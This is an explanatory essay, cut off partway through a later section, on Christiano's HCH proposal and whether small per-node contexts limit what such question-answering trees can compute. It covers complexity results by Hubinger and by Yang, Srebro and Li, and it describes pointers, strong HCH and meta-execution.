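# Does a limited context at each node limit what HCH can compute?

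## What is HCH, and what does it mean to limit what each node sees?

HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is an idealised procedure for answering questions. A person receives a question and may hand parts of it to copies of themselves, who may do the same, forming a tree of people who each handle one piece. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their operators intend), proposed it in 2016. It is part of a plan for training AI on tasks too hard for any one person to judge. Nobody could build the full tree, which may need an unlimited supply of identical people, but researchers use it to reason about what a very large number of small pieces of thinking could achieve together. Each person in the tree, or node, reads little and works briefly, and Christiano and his critics disagree about how much that limits what the whole tree can compute.

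### The definition

In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano (2018) imagines a man, Hugh, with a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano offers this as the best available way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely.

The definition is deliberately circular. H(Q; M) denotes the answer Hugh gives to question Q when he can consult machine M. HCH is a machine M for which M(Q) = H(Q; M) for every Q. Mathematicians call such an M a fixed point because replacing its answers with the ones Hugh gives when he can consult it changes nothing.

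A circular definition can be empty, because if Hugh passes every question on unchanged, no copy does any work. Vaniver, a reader of the post, described how Hugh can avoid this by answering whatever he can and otherwise asking for something smaller. For example, he might see that he could prove a conjecture given three lemmas, and ask for those. The copy working on the first lemma may ask for lemmas of its own, and so on until some copy gets one it can prove directly.

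The equation can also have more than one solution. Another reader, cousin_it, imagined a machine that answers every question with the same message, which is so persuasive that whoever reads it repeats it. That machine also satisfies the definition. Christiano agreed that Hugh's behaviour alone does not determine what HCH is unless the chains of questions end, and that designers would have to do some work to rule out a bad solution. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), there should in theory be only one fixed point if every subquestion is a strict reduction of the original question, with no loops and no endless deferral. The tree then has a lowest level, and each answer above it is built from the answers below.

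Rafael Harth pointed out in the same discussion that HCH is a family of machines, which differ in who the person is and how long each copy may think. A physicist with a week per question and a schoolchild with five minutes give very different trees. The time a copy spends waiting for the copies below it doesn't count toward its limit.

### One question, three levels

Suppose a buyer is choosing between two used cars and wants to know which will cost less overall. The older one is ten years old, costs £6,000 and does 40 miles to the gallon. The newer one is four years old, costs £9,000 and does 60. The buyer drives 12,000 miles a year and will keep the car for five years. One person could answer this with a short calculation, but in this example each node can read only a few lines.

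The tree has seven nodes, all of them the same person. The root, at the top, keeps the purchase prices to itself and asks one copy per car what fuel and repairs will cost over five years. The copy with the older car asks another copy what fuel costs for 60,000 miles at 40 miles to the gallon, and a third what repairs on a ten-year-old car usually cost. The fuel copy remembers that a gallon costs about £6, works out that the car will need 1,500 gallons, and returns £9,000. The repairs copy returns £600 a year. The second-level copy adds five years of repairs to the fuel and returns £12,000. The other branch does the same for the newer car and returns £7,500. The root adds the purchase prices, gets £18,000 for the older car and £16,500 for the newer one, and recommends the newer one.

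| Node | Reads | Never learns |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The buyer's question; the totals £12,000 and £7,500 | How anyone arrived at the totals |
| Second level, older car | A question about one car; the answers £9,000 and £600 a year | That a second car exists, or that anybody is choosing |
| Third level, fuel | A distance and a rate of consumption | The car's age and price |
| Third level, repairs | The car's age | Its price, its fuel use, who is asking |

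Nodes share information only through the wording of their questions and answers. Suppose the buyer had mentioned that all the driving is in town, where cars use more fuel, and the root had left this out of its subquestions. The fuel nodes would return figures that are too low, and no node below the root could notice the error. The root can guard against this by asking another copy what else affects running costs, which uses one more node.

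This tree is an example of weak HCH, in which nodes can only ask subquestions and receive answers. In strong HCH, messages can also contain pointers to other agents, whom a node can question further. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018) also includes a shared external memory in its description of strong HCH. Zhu noted that most people take "HCH" to mean the weak form, while Christiano had come to use it for the strong one, so two people arguing about "HCH" may have different versions in mind.

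### Amplification and distillation

The practical proposal is to approximate the tree through repeated rounds of training. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes how a person H can train a model X this way. In the amplification step, H takes a question, puts subquestions to copies of X, and composes an answer from the replies. In the distillation step, X learns to predict that answer without the intermediate steps. At first X answers at random, so H gets right only the simple questions H can answer unaided, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X for the easy parts of slightly harder questions, X learns to answer those in turn, and the range of questions X can handle slowly widens. OpenAI compared the process to the training of AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that improved by learning from its own searches.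 Unlike Go, where the rules decide who won, this process has no external way to score an answer, so the only standard is how H chooses to combine the pieces.

Each round in effect adds a level to a tree. After one round X stands in for a person working alone, after two for a person with such assistants, and after many for a very deep tree, though only one model has to be run. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, states that with infinite training data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time, a model that learns to imitate a person using that same model tends towards the fixed point of the operation, which is HCH. HCH therefore describes where repeated amplification leads if distillation loses nothing. It is useful because it sets aside the errors of machine learning, so we can ask whether the tree could do the job even with perfect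 copies. Hubinger gives the example of flashes of insight. If hard tasks need them and trees of people cannot reproduce them, a model that imitates such trees will also fall short.

HCH does not describe how the trained model works. Christiano and colleagues explain that training discards the decomposition, and the model may learn shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole. In their experiments, the model received all the facts of each problem, while the component that imitated the person received only questions and answers. Zhu called the relationship between HCH and the trained agents "very commonly misunderstood", since no agent in the process works through problems the way an HCH tree does. A small context at each node therefore restricts the answers the model learns from, but not how much the model reads once trained.

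### Text, time and knowledge

People who discuss small contexts may mean any of three restrictions. The simplest limits how much text a node reads. In the strict sense, per-node context is everything one node can read while it works, including its question, the answers it gets back and its own notes. Christiano and colleagues give the example of asking what the largest risks are in a hundred-page design document. The person who splits up the question looks at small parts of the document as needed, and hopes to reach subquestions that depend on isolated facts.

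A limit on each person's time is separate from a limit on what each person sees. In the comments under Christiano's post, cousin_it proposed a tree of ten levels in which each person thinks for one day and asks ten subquestions. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion people, who together do about three million years of work.

A node is also limited by the knowledge it has before it reads anything. Zhu considers a person who doesn't know calculus and whose tree has to design a rocket. More text and more hours would help this person, but they mainly lack an education.

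Expertise and time help with different tasks. Suppose a mathematician with ten minutes and a novice with a week are both asked, in one line, whether every group with 35 elements is cyclic. (A group is a set with a well-behaved way of combining its members, and it is cyclic if repeatedly combining a single member with itself produces all the others.) The mathematician says yes within a minute, because standard theorems about groups settle the matter. The novice has read just as much and has a thousand times as long, but may still get nowhere. Now suppose both are given a box of 900 letters and asked which of them mention a fire. Mathematical training doesn't help here, so the mathematician gets through only about a dozen letters, while the novice finishes them all within a few days.

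The restrictions trade off against one another, up to a point. A novice can get missing knowledge from a textbook, but then needs a larger context to hold it and many more hours to absorb it. If each person reads only one page, a tree of experts is much more capable than a tree of beginners, so anyone who argues that small contexts cripple the tree should say which restriction is responsible.

The definition of HCH doesn't require the people at its nodes to be untrained workers, such as those on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who read a sentence or two and apply common sense for a few minutes. Hubinger observes that the scheme needs people who can break hard tasks into easier ones, and that only the people who supply the training data need this ability.

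Preparation can go much further. A research team could spend years writing a table of, say, a hundred million possible questions, with the subquestions to ask for each and a rule for combining the answers. A node would then only have to look up its entry. Or the team could write a manual for the person to study in advance and apply to each question. This person is in effect a compressed version of the table, much as a translator can put any ten-word English sentence into German although nobody could print a list of them all. Either way, the node still reads one question and works for a few minutes, but it draws on years of other people's planning.

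This weakens part of the appeal of HCH, which was that ordinary human judgement would cope with problems its designers had not foreseen. The more the designers settle beforehand, the more HCH depends on their foresight. A person with a manual still has some of that judgement and can guess what a misspelt question meant, whereas a lookup table would have no entry for it.

### Why the contexts are short

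The practical reason to limit each node's time and text, even when its knowledge is extensive, is that training data is expensive. A model needs many examples of people doing a node's job to learn to do it. In the toy problems of Christiano and colleagues, such as finding the distance between two points in a small network, the model needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while learning the same tasks directly from correct answers took tens of millions of examples. They used a simple program in place of the person, so the examples were cheap, and they expected realistic tasks to need far more of them.

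Suppose 30,000 examples were enough. At ten minutes each, they would take 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of one person's working time. At a month each, they would take 2,500 years. A model that has already learned from a large body of ordinary text may need fewer examples, but each month-long example would still take about a thousand times as long as a ten-minute one. That difference in time is enough reason to favour minutes over months, though some designs shrink the context much further for security.

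A model trained on ten-minute examples could think usefully for a month if the long work repeats the steps of short work, as in multiplying large numbers. For other kinds of work, this is doubtful. Someone who has spent three weeks on a problem has usually picked up concepts and habits that no ten-minute record contains, so the model would have no examples of how to go on from there. HCH avoids this difficulty by replacing one long stretch of thought with many short ones, each of which resembles the examples. It assumes that the short stretches, suitably arranged, can do what the long one would have done.

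That bet involves three questions that people often conflate. The first is whether any arrangement of small-context nodes, however large, can produce the right answer. The second is how much computation this takes, since an arrangement that needs more nodes than there are atoms in the Earth is useful only if a trained model can learn to skip most of the work. The third is whether anyone in the tree understands the result. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky (2018) recalls pressing Christiano on what a large aggregate of small agents would look like in practice. Christiano described people who live for a single day and route messages around the phone numbers of other agents, with "nobody having any concept of the global picture". Yudkowsky compared this to the thought experiment in which people produce fluent Chinese by shuffling slips of paper according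 to rules, though none of them knows any Chinese. A tree like that could return a correct answer with an acceptable amount of computation, yet contain no one who could explain it.

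## What can small-context nodes compute by only asking and answering questions?

In weak HCH, a fixed cap on question length limits what the tree can compute, however many nodes it has. The tree can still compute much more than the size of one node suggests, because nodes can run very long programs using only short questions.

### A finite table of questions

Suppose that no question may exceed b bits, that messages contain no pointers, and that the nodes are deterministic. There are then 2^(b+1) − 1 possible questions, including the empty one. Every node is the same person starting afresh, so its answer depends only on its question. A table with one row for each possible question therefore describes the tree completely. For b = 20, the table has 2,097,151 rows, however many nodes the tree has.

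The table also limits the depth of the tree. If a question comes up again below itself, the copy that receives it asks the same questions as before, and that branch never ends. So in a tree that finishes, no downward path repeats a question, and no path can be longer than the table.

Questions of a useful length give the table more than enough rows. A question of 1,000 characters has about 8,000 bits, so the number of possible questions has 2,409 digits. But the root's question has to contain the whole input, so for a fixed b the input can't be longer than b bits. If a question holds one page, the tree can't check a 300-page novel for contradictions. The usual way past this limit is to use pointers, which let a node mention a text it hasn't read. Mathematical results about weak HCH do without pointers. They let the context grow with the input and concern how fast it has to grow.

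### One memory cell at a time

A tree can run a program whose memory is far too big for any node to read. The simplest demonstration uses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a long strip of cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that sits over one cell at a time. At each step the head reads its cell, writes a symbol there, and moves at most one cell to the left or right. A short fixed table of rules determines each step from the symbol and from which of a few internal states the machine is in. Such a machine can run any program, though often slowly.

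Each cell's record consists of its symbol and, if the head is there, the machine's state. The record for cell i at time t depends only on the records for cell i and its two neighbours at time t − 1, because the head moves at most one cell per step.

A node can therefore answer "What is in cell i at time t?" by asking three copies about those three cells at time t − 1 and looking up the rule. A node asked about time 0 reports what was in the cell at the start. Each node needs room for two numbers, three short replies and the rules, and never sees the whole strip.

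Suppose the program runs for 1,000 steps and writes its answer in cell 0. The root asks about cell 0 at time 1,000. That leads to questions about three cells at time 999, five at time 998, and so on down to 2,001 cells at time 0. Naming a time takes 10 bits and naming a cell takes 11, so the indices in each question take 21 bits. In total, there are 1 + 3 + 5 + ... + 2,001 = 1,001² = 1,002,001 different questions.

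That count assumes memoisation, meaning that each answer is stored once a node has worked it out. Without it, the tree recomputes the same cells many times. Every node above the bottom level calls three more, so the bottom level alone has 3^1000 calls, a number with 478 digits.

| Steps in the program | Bits to name a cell and a time | Different questions | Calls at the bottom level if nothing stores answers |
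|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 27 |
| 10 | 9 | 121 | 59,049 |
| 1,000 | 21 | 1,002,001 | about 10^477 |
| 1,000,000 | 41 | about 10^12 | about 10^477,121 |

A program that runs a thousand times longer needs only 20 more bits in each question. The context each node needs therefore grows slowly in this construction, but the number of calls becomes impractically large. The ideal HCH has no store of answers to reuse, but its size is unlimited, so the repeated work doesn't affect what it can compute.

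In practice, distillation could replace the store. If a model already answers every question about time t − 1 correctly, a person can answer any question about time t by calling it three times. A thousand rounds of training would then take the model from time 0 to time 1,000, one step per round. But this works only if the model can learn roughly a million answers without error, and the contents of a program's memory may have no pattern that makes them easy to learn.

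Nodes that understand only one small table of rules are enough to run a program in this way, though whether doing so counts as reasoning is a separate question.

### What Hubinger proved

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Hubinger uses a similar construction to compare weak HCH with other proposals for training AI. He compares them using complexity classes, which group yes-or-no problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. He assumes a human who can reliably solve any problem in P and nothing harder. P contains the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. He also assumes that the models may be arbitrarily powerful, that training makes them optimal, and that the human can consult them during training.

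On these assumptions, a proposal "accesses" a class if the human has some strategy under which an optimal model gives the right answer to every problem in the class. The human needs only a reason to trust the answer, given that the model is optimal, and doesn't have to be able to check it.

His proof for weak HCH in that post reaches PSPACE, the problems solvable with memory polynomial in the input's length, however long the computation takes. Each node receives the entire tape of a Turing machine, carries out one step, asks a copy of itself what the machine will output from there, and returns the copy's answer unchanged. The proof covers only programs that use polynomial memory because each node has to be able to read the whole tape.

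A follow-up post, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, removes that restriction by asking about single cells. EXP is the class of problems solvable in at most 2^(n^k) steps for some constant k, where n is the input's length. Each of Hubinger's nodes answers one of two questions about step i: what state the machine is in and what symbol is under its head, or what symbol lies j places from the head. The numbers i and j may be exponentially large, but the human can read them because they have only polynomially many digits. One of the post's rules for answering mistakenly returns the old symbol for the cell the head has just left, instead of the symbol the head wrote there. Looking up the machine's transition rule once more fixes this.

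For comparison, Hubinger puts imitation of an unaided human at P and debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, at PSPACE. Every entry on his list is a lower bound, so later proofs may raise it, as happened with weak HCH within the same month.

A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* objected to taking the human's powers literally. Multiplying a trillion numbers together is a problem in P, yet no person can do it, while the commenter could solve small examples of problems that are probably outside P. Complexity classes describe how quickly the work grows as inputs get longer, but people have fixed limits. Another commenter argued that if no physical machine can solve problems outside P, then nobody can build the optimal models that these proofs describe, and arguments that those models would be safe don't cover the ones people actually train.

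Both objections limit what the proofs tell us about people. A human who can solve anything in P can read more as the problem grows, while a person who reads one page and stops is subject to the finite-table limit. The proofs still show that a tree of nodes can carry out a computation too large for any one node to hold in view.

### How far a context of a given size can reach

Hubinger's results do not settle whether a cleverer arrangement could do more with the same context. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) answer this in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* with upper bounds as well as lower bounds. They study a language model with one tool that opens a fresh context for a subtask and another that closes it and returns only the final answer to the parent. This is weak HCH with a model in place of the person, except that the calls run one after another.

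They distinguish the total text stored across all unfinished calls from local space, the largest context that any single call uses. Here n is the length of the input, and S(n) is the local space allowed on inputs of that length. Their main theorem requires S(n) ≥ n, so that the input fits in the context. It states that deep recursion with local space proportional to S(n) can solve every problem in TIME(2^O(S(n))). This class contains all problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps exponential in S(n). The O means "up to a constant multiple".

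The proof uses five kinds of question about a Turing machine, including what state it is in at a given time, where its head is, and which symbol is in a given cell. Apart from the input, each context needs only enough room for a time and a position. Without stored answers, a program of T steps may need around 4^T calls, nested to a depth of about T, which is the same as in the three-cell construction or slightly worse.

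Yang and colleagues also show that a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, can do the work of each node. A single network of fixed size is enough for all input lengths. They specify what the network must compute and show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training would find them.

The upper bound covers a much wider family of systems, in which a controlling program may use several models and tools, rewrite their instructions, and decide when to open a subtask. Suppose no call holds more than L symbols, where L is at least the length of the input, and the tools need at most time exponential in L and memory proportional to L. Then every problem such a system can decide lies in TIME(2^O(L)). A richer controller doesn't let the system solve more problems, though it may be more convenient.

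The proof uses the finite table again. We list every possible question of up to L symbols and mark all the answers as unknown. We then go through the list repeatedly, filling in each answer that depends only on answers already there. Every useful pass fills in at least one row, so there can't be more useful passes than rows. The procedure therefore takes time exponential in L. This upper bound matches the construction, so a tree of calls can do anything that takes time exponential in the size of its context, and nothing that takes longer.

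Much of this power comes from the depth of the recursion. Yang and colleagues prove that if the depth stays constant as inputs grow, the system can solve only the problems in SPACE(S(n)), which are those solvable with memory proportional to S(n). A model that works in a single context and summarises it whenever it fills up can solve the same class of problems. Without recursion or summarising, the model has to stop after about S(n) steps because its context is full.

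| Arrangement | What it can solve with local space S(n) | If S(n) is a power of n |
|---|---|---|
| One context, nothing deleted | Problems needing about S(n) steps, and at most roughly S(n)² | P |
| One context, summarised as it fills | SPACE(S(n)) | PSPACE |
| Calls nested to a constant depth | SPACE(S(n)) | PSPACE |
| Calls nested as deeply as needed | TIME(2^O(S(n))) | EXP |

The tree that cousin_it proposed has 1.1 billion people and a constant depth of ten levels. Its people could work at the same time and finish sooner than one worker who keeps a summary, but asymptotically the tree solves no wider class of problems than that worker.

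### Chains and trees

A worker with a summary is equivalent to a chain of workers, each of whom reads a summary, does a little work and leaves a new summary of the same size. Yang and colleagues use such a chain in their proof for constant depth. Each worker starts with a summary of up to N tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The worker adds one token for each step of the program until there are 2N new ones, compresses everything back to N, and passes the new summary to the next worker. The context never exceeds about 3N tokens, and the total amount of writing is proportional to the length of the program. When the program's memory fits in the summary, the chain takes far less computation than a tree that keeps recalculating.

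A chain is limited by memory rather than time, because everything that any later worker will need has to fit in a note of S bits. A note of that size can take 2^S different forms, so the workers can go on for up to 2^S handovers before a note repeats and they start repeating the same steps.

The tree avoids this because a node that needs to know what a cell contained earlier asks a copy to work it out again, instead of reading it from a record. In the 1,000-step example, the machine may have written on about 1,000 cells, so a chain that follows it step by step needs a note of about 1,000 bits, while the tree's questions contain 21 bits of indices.

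A deep tree can do anything a chain can with a context of about the same size, but the claim that it can do more rests on an assumption. Some problem solvable in 2^O(S) steps must be unsolvable by any program whose memory is proportional to S. Otherwise, a chain could get the same answers by running a different program that uses less memory. For contexts that grow as a power of the input length, it is enough that PSPACE and EXP are different classes. Yang and colleagues describe this as widely believed, but their theorems don't prove it.

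The comparison between chains and trees doesn't depend on the exponential-time hypothesis, a related assumption that OpenAI's AI systems disproved in October 2026, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026). The hypothesis was that every method for solving 3-SAT takes a number of steps exponential in the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each offering up to three alternatives, can all hold at once. Researchers had derived many other results from the hypothesis. *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) reports that the question of whether P equals NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, was still open in November.

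Another of OpenAI's proofs shows that letting the workers in a chain toss coins doesn't help them solve more problems, at least when the note holds only a few numbers, each just large enough to pick out a position in the input. If such a chain can solve a problem with coins in a reasonable time and seldom makes mistakes, then a chain with notes of about the same size can solve it without them. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) mention this computer-checked proof in *Complexity and Lean*.

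### When the context is shorter than the input

The condition S(n) ≥ n in the theorem of Yang and colleagues matters in practice. The cell questions all lead back to time 0, where some node has to know the input. In weak HCH a node knows only what its question contains, so every node that might need the input has to receive it. Yang and colleagues remark that recursion cannot make a context shorter than the text a call must read. If the answer is one sentence in a long document, splitting up the reasoning doesn't help until something has found that sentence.

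The proof separates the input from the notes. A context needs n tokens for the input, plus notes whose length grows with the logarithm of the program's running time. For a program that runs for n² or n³ steps, nearly all of the context is therefore the input. What could nodes do if they kept only the notes and looked up single symbols of the input when they needed them?

Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer answered this question long before HCH, in their 1981 work on alternating machines, whose computations branch like a tree. At some branching points the machine accepts if at least one branch accepts, and at others only if all of them do. Each point on the tree corresponds to a node that asks yes-or-no questions and combines the replies with "or" or "and". Alternating machines that can read any symbol of the input, and whose working memory is logarithmic in the input's length,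 can solve exactly the problems in P.

For example, suppose the input describes a circuit with a million gates, each of which outputs true or false depending on two earlier gates, and the question is what the last gate outputs. A gate's number takes 20 bits. A node asked "What does gate 614,203 output?" looks up one line of the description and finds, say, that the gate outputs true if gates 88,012 and 590,771 both do. It asks two copies about those gates and combines their answers. The node's notes contain only a few gate numbers, even though the description is tens of millions of bits long.

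The tree cannot compute anything outside P. With notes of c × log n bits, there are only about n^c different notes, so an ordinary computer can fill in a table of the answers to all of them in polynomial time. The tree can also compute everything in P, because any polynomial-time program can be broken into questions about what a given memory cell holds at a given step, and the indices of the cell and step fit in logarithmic space.

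A chain with equally short notes seems to be much weaker. It can solve exactly the problems solvable in logarithmic memory, a class called L. Any method for evaluating circuits in logarithmic memory would give one for every other problem in P. So if such chains could evaluate every circuit, L and P would be the same class, which few complexity theorists expect.

P covers most of what people use computers for, so a tree with very small contexts could in principle do nearly all of it. But the node in the circuit example looks up a line that nobody sent to it, which weak HCH doesn't allow. If nodes can only ask and answer questions, either every node must be given the whole input or the problem can't be posed at all.

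### Models that learned to split a search

Yang and colleagues also trained models to work this way on two kinds of search. The first was SAT, which resembles 3-SAT but allows any number of alternatives in each condition. They presented the conditions as puzzles about people. In one example, Alice and Carol might each join a project. If either joins, the other must too, at least one of them must join, and they can't both join. No arrangement satisfies all of these conditions.

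The model looks for an arrangement by trial and error. It assumes that Alice joins and calls a copy of itself, which may assume something about Carol and call another copy. When a copy finds a contradiction, it returns "no", and its parent tries the opposite assumption. Each copy gets the original puzzle and the assumptions made so far on its own branch of the search, but not the other branches.

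The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on searches that a standard algorithm had carried out on puzzles with at most 30 conditions. They then tested it on 100 new puzzles at each of three levels, where guessing gives 50%. The model got 98% right on easy puzzles, 95% on medium ones and 64% on hard ones, which had 31 to 50 conditions. Qwen3-235B, which has almost 80 times as many parameters, scored 88%, 65% and 51% when only prompted with such puzzles.

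This comparison mixes two effects, since the small model had practised on such puzzles and the large one had not. The 64% score on hard puzzles is also modest. A guesser's score on 100 puzzles varies by about five points either way, so some of the method carried over to longer searches, but much of it didn't.

The Go experiment, on a 4 × 4 board, is a cleaner test. Three copies of the same small network, with about 3.2 million parameters, learned from the same 80,000 positions and proofs of which player wins. One copy wrote out the whole proof in a single context. Another also worked in a single context but replaced each finished part with its result, like the worker who keeps a summary. The third called itself on each new position and got back only "win" or "lose".

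| | Whole proof in one context | One context with summaries | Recursive calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs reproduced exactly, similar positions | 73.4% | 71.0% | 91.8% |
| Proofs reproduced exactly, longer proofs than in training | 1.0% | 5.6% | 38.5% |
| Correct winner, with a valid proof | 81.6% | 90.6% | 96.9% |
| Largest context needed, in tokens | 16,356 | 595 | 54 |

All three networks score between 96.5% and 99.2% when they only have to name the winner. Yang and colleagues give these scores little weight because, on such a small board, a network can often get the right answer through a shortcut or a faulty proof. The networks' scores differ more when the proof must also be correct, especially when it is longer than any in the training data.

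The 54 tokens are enough because a 4 × 4 position is short. Each call receives the whole position, so the experiment meets the condition that the input fits in the context. The networks also didn't have to learn how to divide the problem, because the solver's proofs specified which positions to ask about and in what order.

The theorems assume nodes that never make mistakes, which is demanding in long computations. The longer proofs contain 316 calls on average, so a success rate of 38.5% corresponds to about three errors per thousand calls, if the errors are evenly spread. This estimate is favourable because the test gave the network the correct text up to each point, so no mistake could affect a later step. At the same rate, the 1,000-step program, with its 1,002,001 different questions, would produce about 3,000 wrong answers, any one of which could change the verdict.

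## What do pointers, shared memory and meta-execution add?

A cap on question length reduces weak HCH to a finite table, and pointers remove this limit. A pointer is a label, such as [red], that a node can open or pass on unread. The short question "Which is longer, [red] or [blue]?" could be about any two books ever written. A node can still see only finitely many different sentences, but the labels can refer to arbitrarily large and varied things.

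*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from the research organisation Ought, gives the example of sorting a list of a million items. The list is too long for a question in weak HCH, but with pointers the root reads only "Sort [purple]", where [purple] is a pointer to the list.

Suppose [purple] is a pointer to a list, and it opens into two halves, each half opens into two quarters, and so on down to single items. A node with a list to sort asks one copy to sort each half and another copy to merge the results. The merging node compares the first item in each sorted half, picks the smaller one, and asks a further copy to merge the rest. It replies with the item it picked, followed by a pointer to that copy's answer. Halving a million items down to single items takes about 20 rounds, so the tree makes at most about 20 million comparisons, and no node sees more than two items.

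### What makes HCH "strong"

Strong HCH is the version of HCH with pointers, but accounts of it differ. Ought credits Christiano's post *Strong HCH* with the idea of an internal dialogue. In weak HCH, a copy disappears once it has answered. In an internal dialogue, a node creates an agent and gets a pointer to it, say @1. When the node sends @1 a question, it gets an answer and a new pointer, @2, to the same agent with the exchange in its memory. A follow-up question to @2 can build on the first answer, while @1 still points to the agent as it was before the first question. Nodes can also include these pointers in their messages so that others can question the agent.

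In Zhu's version, the people in the tree can also talk to each other directly, and they can both read and write to the shared memory. Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* uses a simpler version, where messages may contain pointers to text, which may contain further pointers.

The tree can compute the same things whether the pointers lead to texts or to agents, because an agent can store data. A node gives the agent a symbol and a pointer to another such agent, and any node that asks later can get both back. What the tree can compute depends on whether nodes can pass on things they haven't read, and whether the supply of such things is unlimited. Ought, Zhu and Hubinger all describe versions that allow this.

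The choice does affect how much each node has to keep in context. If an agent remembers its earlier conversations, its context grows with each one. An agent that is asked a thousand questions by the same node has to keep a thousand exchanges in mind, and the tree again amounts to one person thinking for a long time.

Ought discusses a practical version of this problem. Nobody can save a person's state of mind and restart from it, so a different worker would have to handle each message using a written record of the conversation. Ought gives each worker only 15 minutes and wants to cap the visible part of the record at a fixed size. The record of a long dialogue therefore has to contain pointers to its earlier parts.

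### Meta-execution step by step

Meta-execution is Christiano's detailed proposal for building a more capable agent from copies of a weaker one, with strong HCH as its main component. Its basic object is a message, which consists of text and pointers to other messages or to agents. A short message can represent a very large object because its pointers can lead to messages with pointers of their own.

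The process starts with the message "What should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]?" A newly created agent sees only this line, not the contents of [red] or [blue]. The table shows the four things an agent can do, using the example of a request to find the lowest price in a long list.

| Operation | What the agent gets | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Look behind a pointer | The text of that message, with any pointers in it still closed | Opens [blue] and reads "Find the lowest price in [green]" |
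| Spawn an agent | A pointer to an agent who has seen nothing yet | Gets the pointer [grey] |
| Send a message to an agent | The reply, and a pointer to the agent in its new state | Asks [grey] "What is the lowest price in [green]?" and receives [gold] |
| Reply | Nothing, because its work ends here | Replies "Output [gold] and stay in state [red]" |

The agent behind [grey] opens [green], finds that the list consists of two halves, asks further agents for the lowest price in each half, and returns the lower of the two. Those agents do the same with their halves. Finding the lowest of a million prices this way takes 999,999 comparisons, each made by a different agent. The first agent never sees a price and doesn't need to know how long the list is.

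The final reply is itself a message and may be full of pointers, so the system can't simply print it. In Christiano's solution, the system asks more questions, starting with what string the agent should output, then what its first character is and what string remains without it. To identify a character, the system asks for its numerical code, then whether this number is zero and, if not, whether it is even or odd. It then asks the same about half the number, rounded down, and continues until the number is zero. The answers give all the code's binary digits. The letter Y, for example, has the code 89, which takes 15 such questions.

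Everything ultimately depends on replies of "yes" or "no", and the system can ask again if an agent replies with anything else. The agent's new state doesn't need to be reduced to such replies, because it is also a message and later agents can open the parts they need.

Each run can also have a budget, such as a billion operations. Looking at something or sending a message uses one operation, and an agent that wants a reply must send part of its remaining budget with the question. The agent that answers may return whatever it hasn't used. An agent that runs out must reply immediately, though the reply can explain why it needs more. A budget ensures that every run ends, but no single budget is large enough for every program.

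Normally a node reads a question and decides what to do. In meta-execution, a second tree works out what the node should do, and this extra layer is the "meta" in the name. The people in the second tree see the question only through pointers. In an example from Ought, they start from something like "the question that starts with word #2 and continues with words #3", where #2 expands to a first letter and the letters after it.

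This layer has two uses. First, if someone makes a decision without opening a pointer, the decision holds for anything that might be behind it, so the advice to split a list in half before sorting it applies to every list. Second, if reading the whole question would make a person malfunction, people who each see only a fragment may be able to handle it safely. But the extra layer requires many more nodes, because each decision now takes its own tree. A task with 10,000 decisions that take 1,000 nodes each needs ten million nodes.

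### Why nothing may change

Messages and agents in meta-execution are immutable, meaning they cannot be changed once created. When agent A answers a question, the asker gets a pointer to a new agent, A′, that remembers the exchange, and A stays the same. If someone sends the message "sort the list [purple]" and gets back "the sorted version is [black]", [purple] still points to the unsorted list. This style is called functional programming, and Christiano compares meta-execution to Lisp, a language known for it.

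Christiano's reason for the rule is that it reduces what the agents need to know. A program that overwrites its own memory relies on conventions about which parts may change and what depends on them staying the same. These conventions differ between programs, and the agents would have to know the right ones from the outset. If nothing ever changes, an agent needs to know only what counts as an accurate and helpful answer to the question it has received. Ought gives the similar reason that each node can return whatever would be most helpful to the agent who asked.

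Suppose the nodes comparing two used cars shared a notepad recording that the buyer will drive 60,000 miles. The node working on fuel converts the figure to kilometres for its own calculation and replaces it with 96,600. A node working on repairs then reads the new figure as miles and budgets for a worn-out car. Anyone who checked the fuel node's question and answer would find nothing wrong with them. If messages are immutable, the fuel node can only write a new message with the distance in kilometres, and the repairs node's pointer still leads to the original.

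Making messages immutable reduces HCH's efficiency a little but doesn't limit what it can compute. Suppose the nodes store a memory of about a billion cells as a binary tree of messages with 30 levels of branching. To change one cell, they write a new message for that cell and new versions of the 30 messages above it, and reuse the rest. An update therefore takes 31 new messages, while an ordinary computer would overwrite one cell. The read-write memory in Zhu's account is faster and more convenient, but it doesn't let HCH solve any more problems.

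Immutability is harder to maintain when the tree interacts with the outside world, since nobody can rewind a conversation with a customer. Ought suggests giving the tree a pointer to the customer that nodes can't copy. Sending a message uses up the pointer, and the customer's reply comes with a new one. A node that passes the pointer to another node loses it. Alternatively, the system could put everything the customer has said so far behind an ordinary pointer and rerun the whole computation after each new remark.

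Ought also considers trees in which workers can return to earlier answers and improve them. When an answer changes, the system marks the work that depends on it as out of date, so that another worker will revisit that work. This is a form of shared memory in which the system, rather than the workers, tracks what each change affects.

### Running any program with a constant view

With pointers, nodes can run a Turing machine without numbering its memory cells. They store the machine's tape as two lists, one going left from the head and one going right, with the nearest cell first. Each list consists of a symbol and a pointer to the rest of the list. A node sees the machine's state, the symbol under the head, and a pointer to each list.

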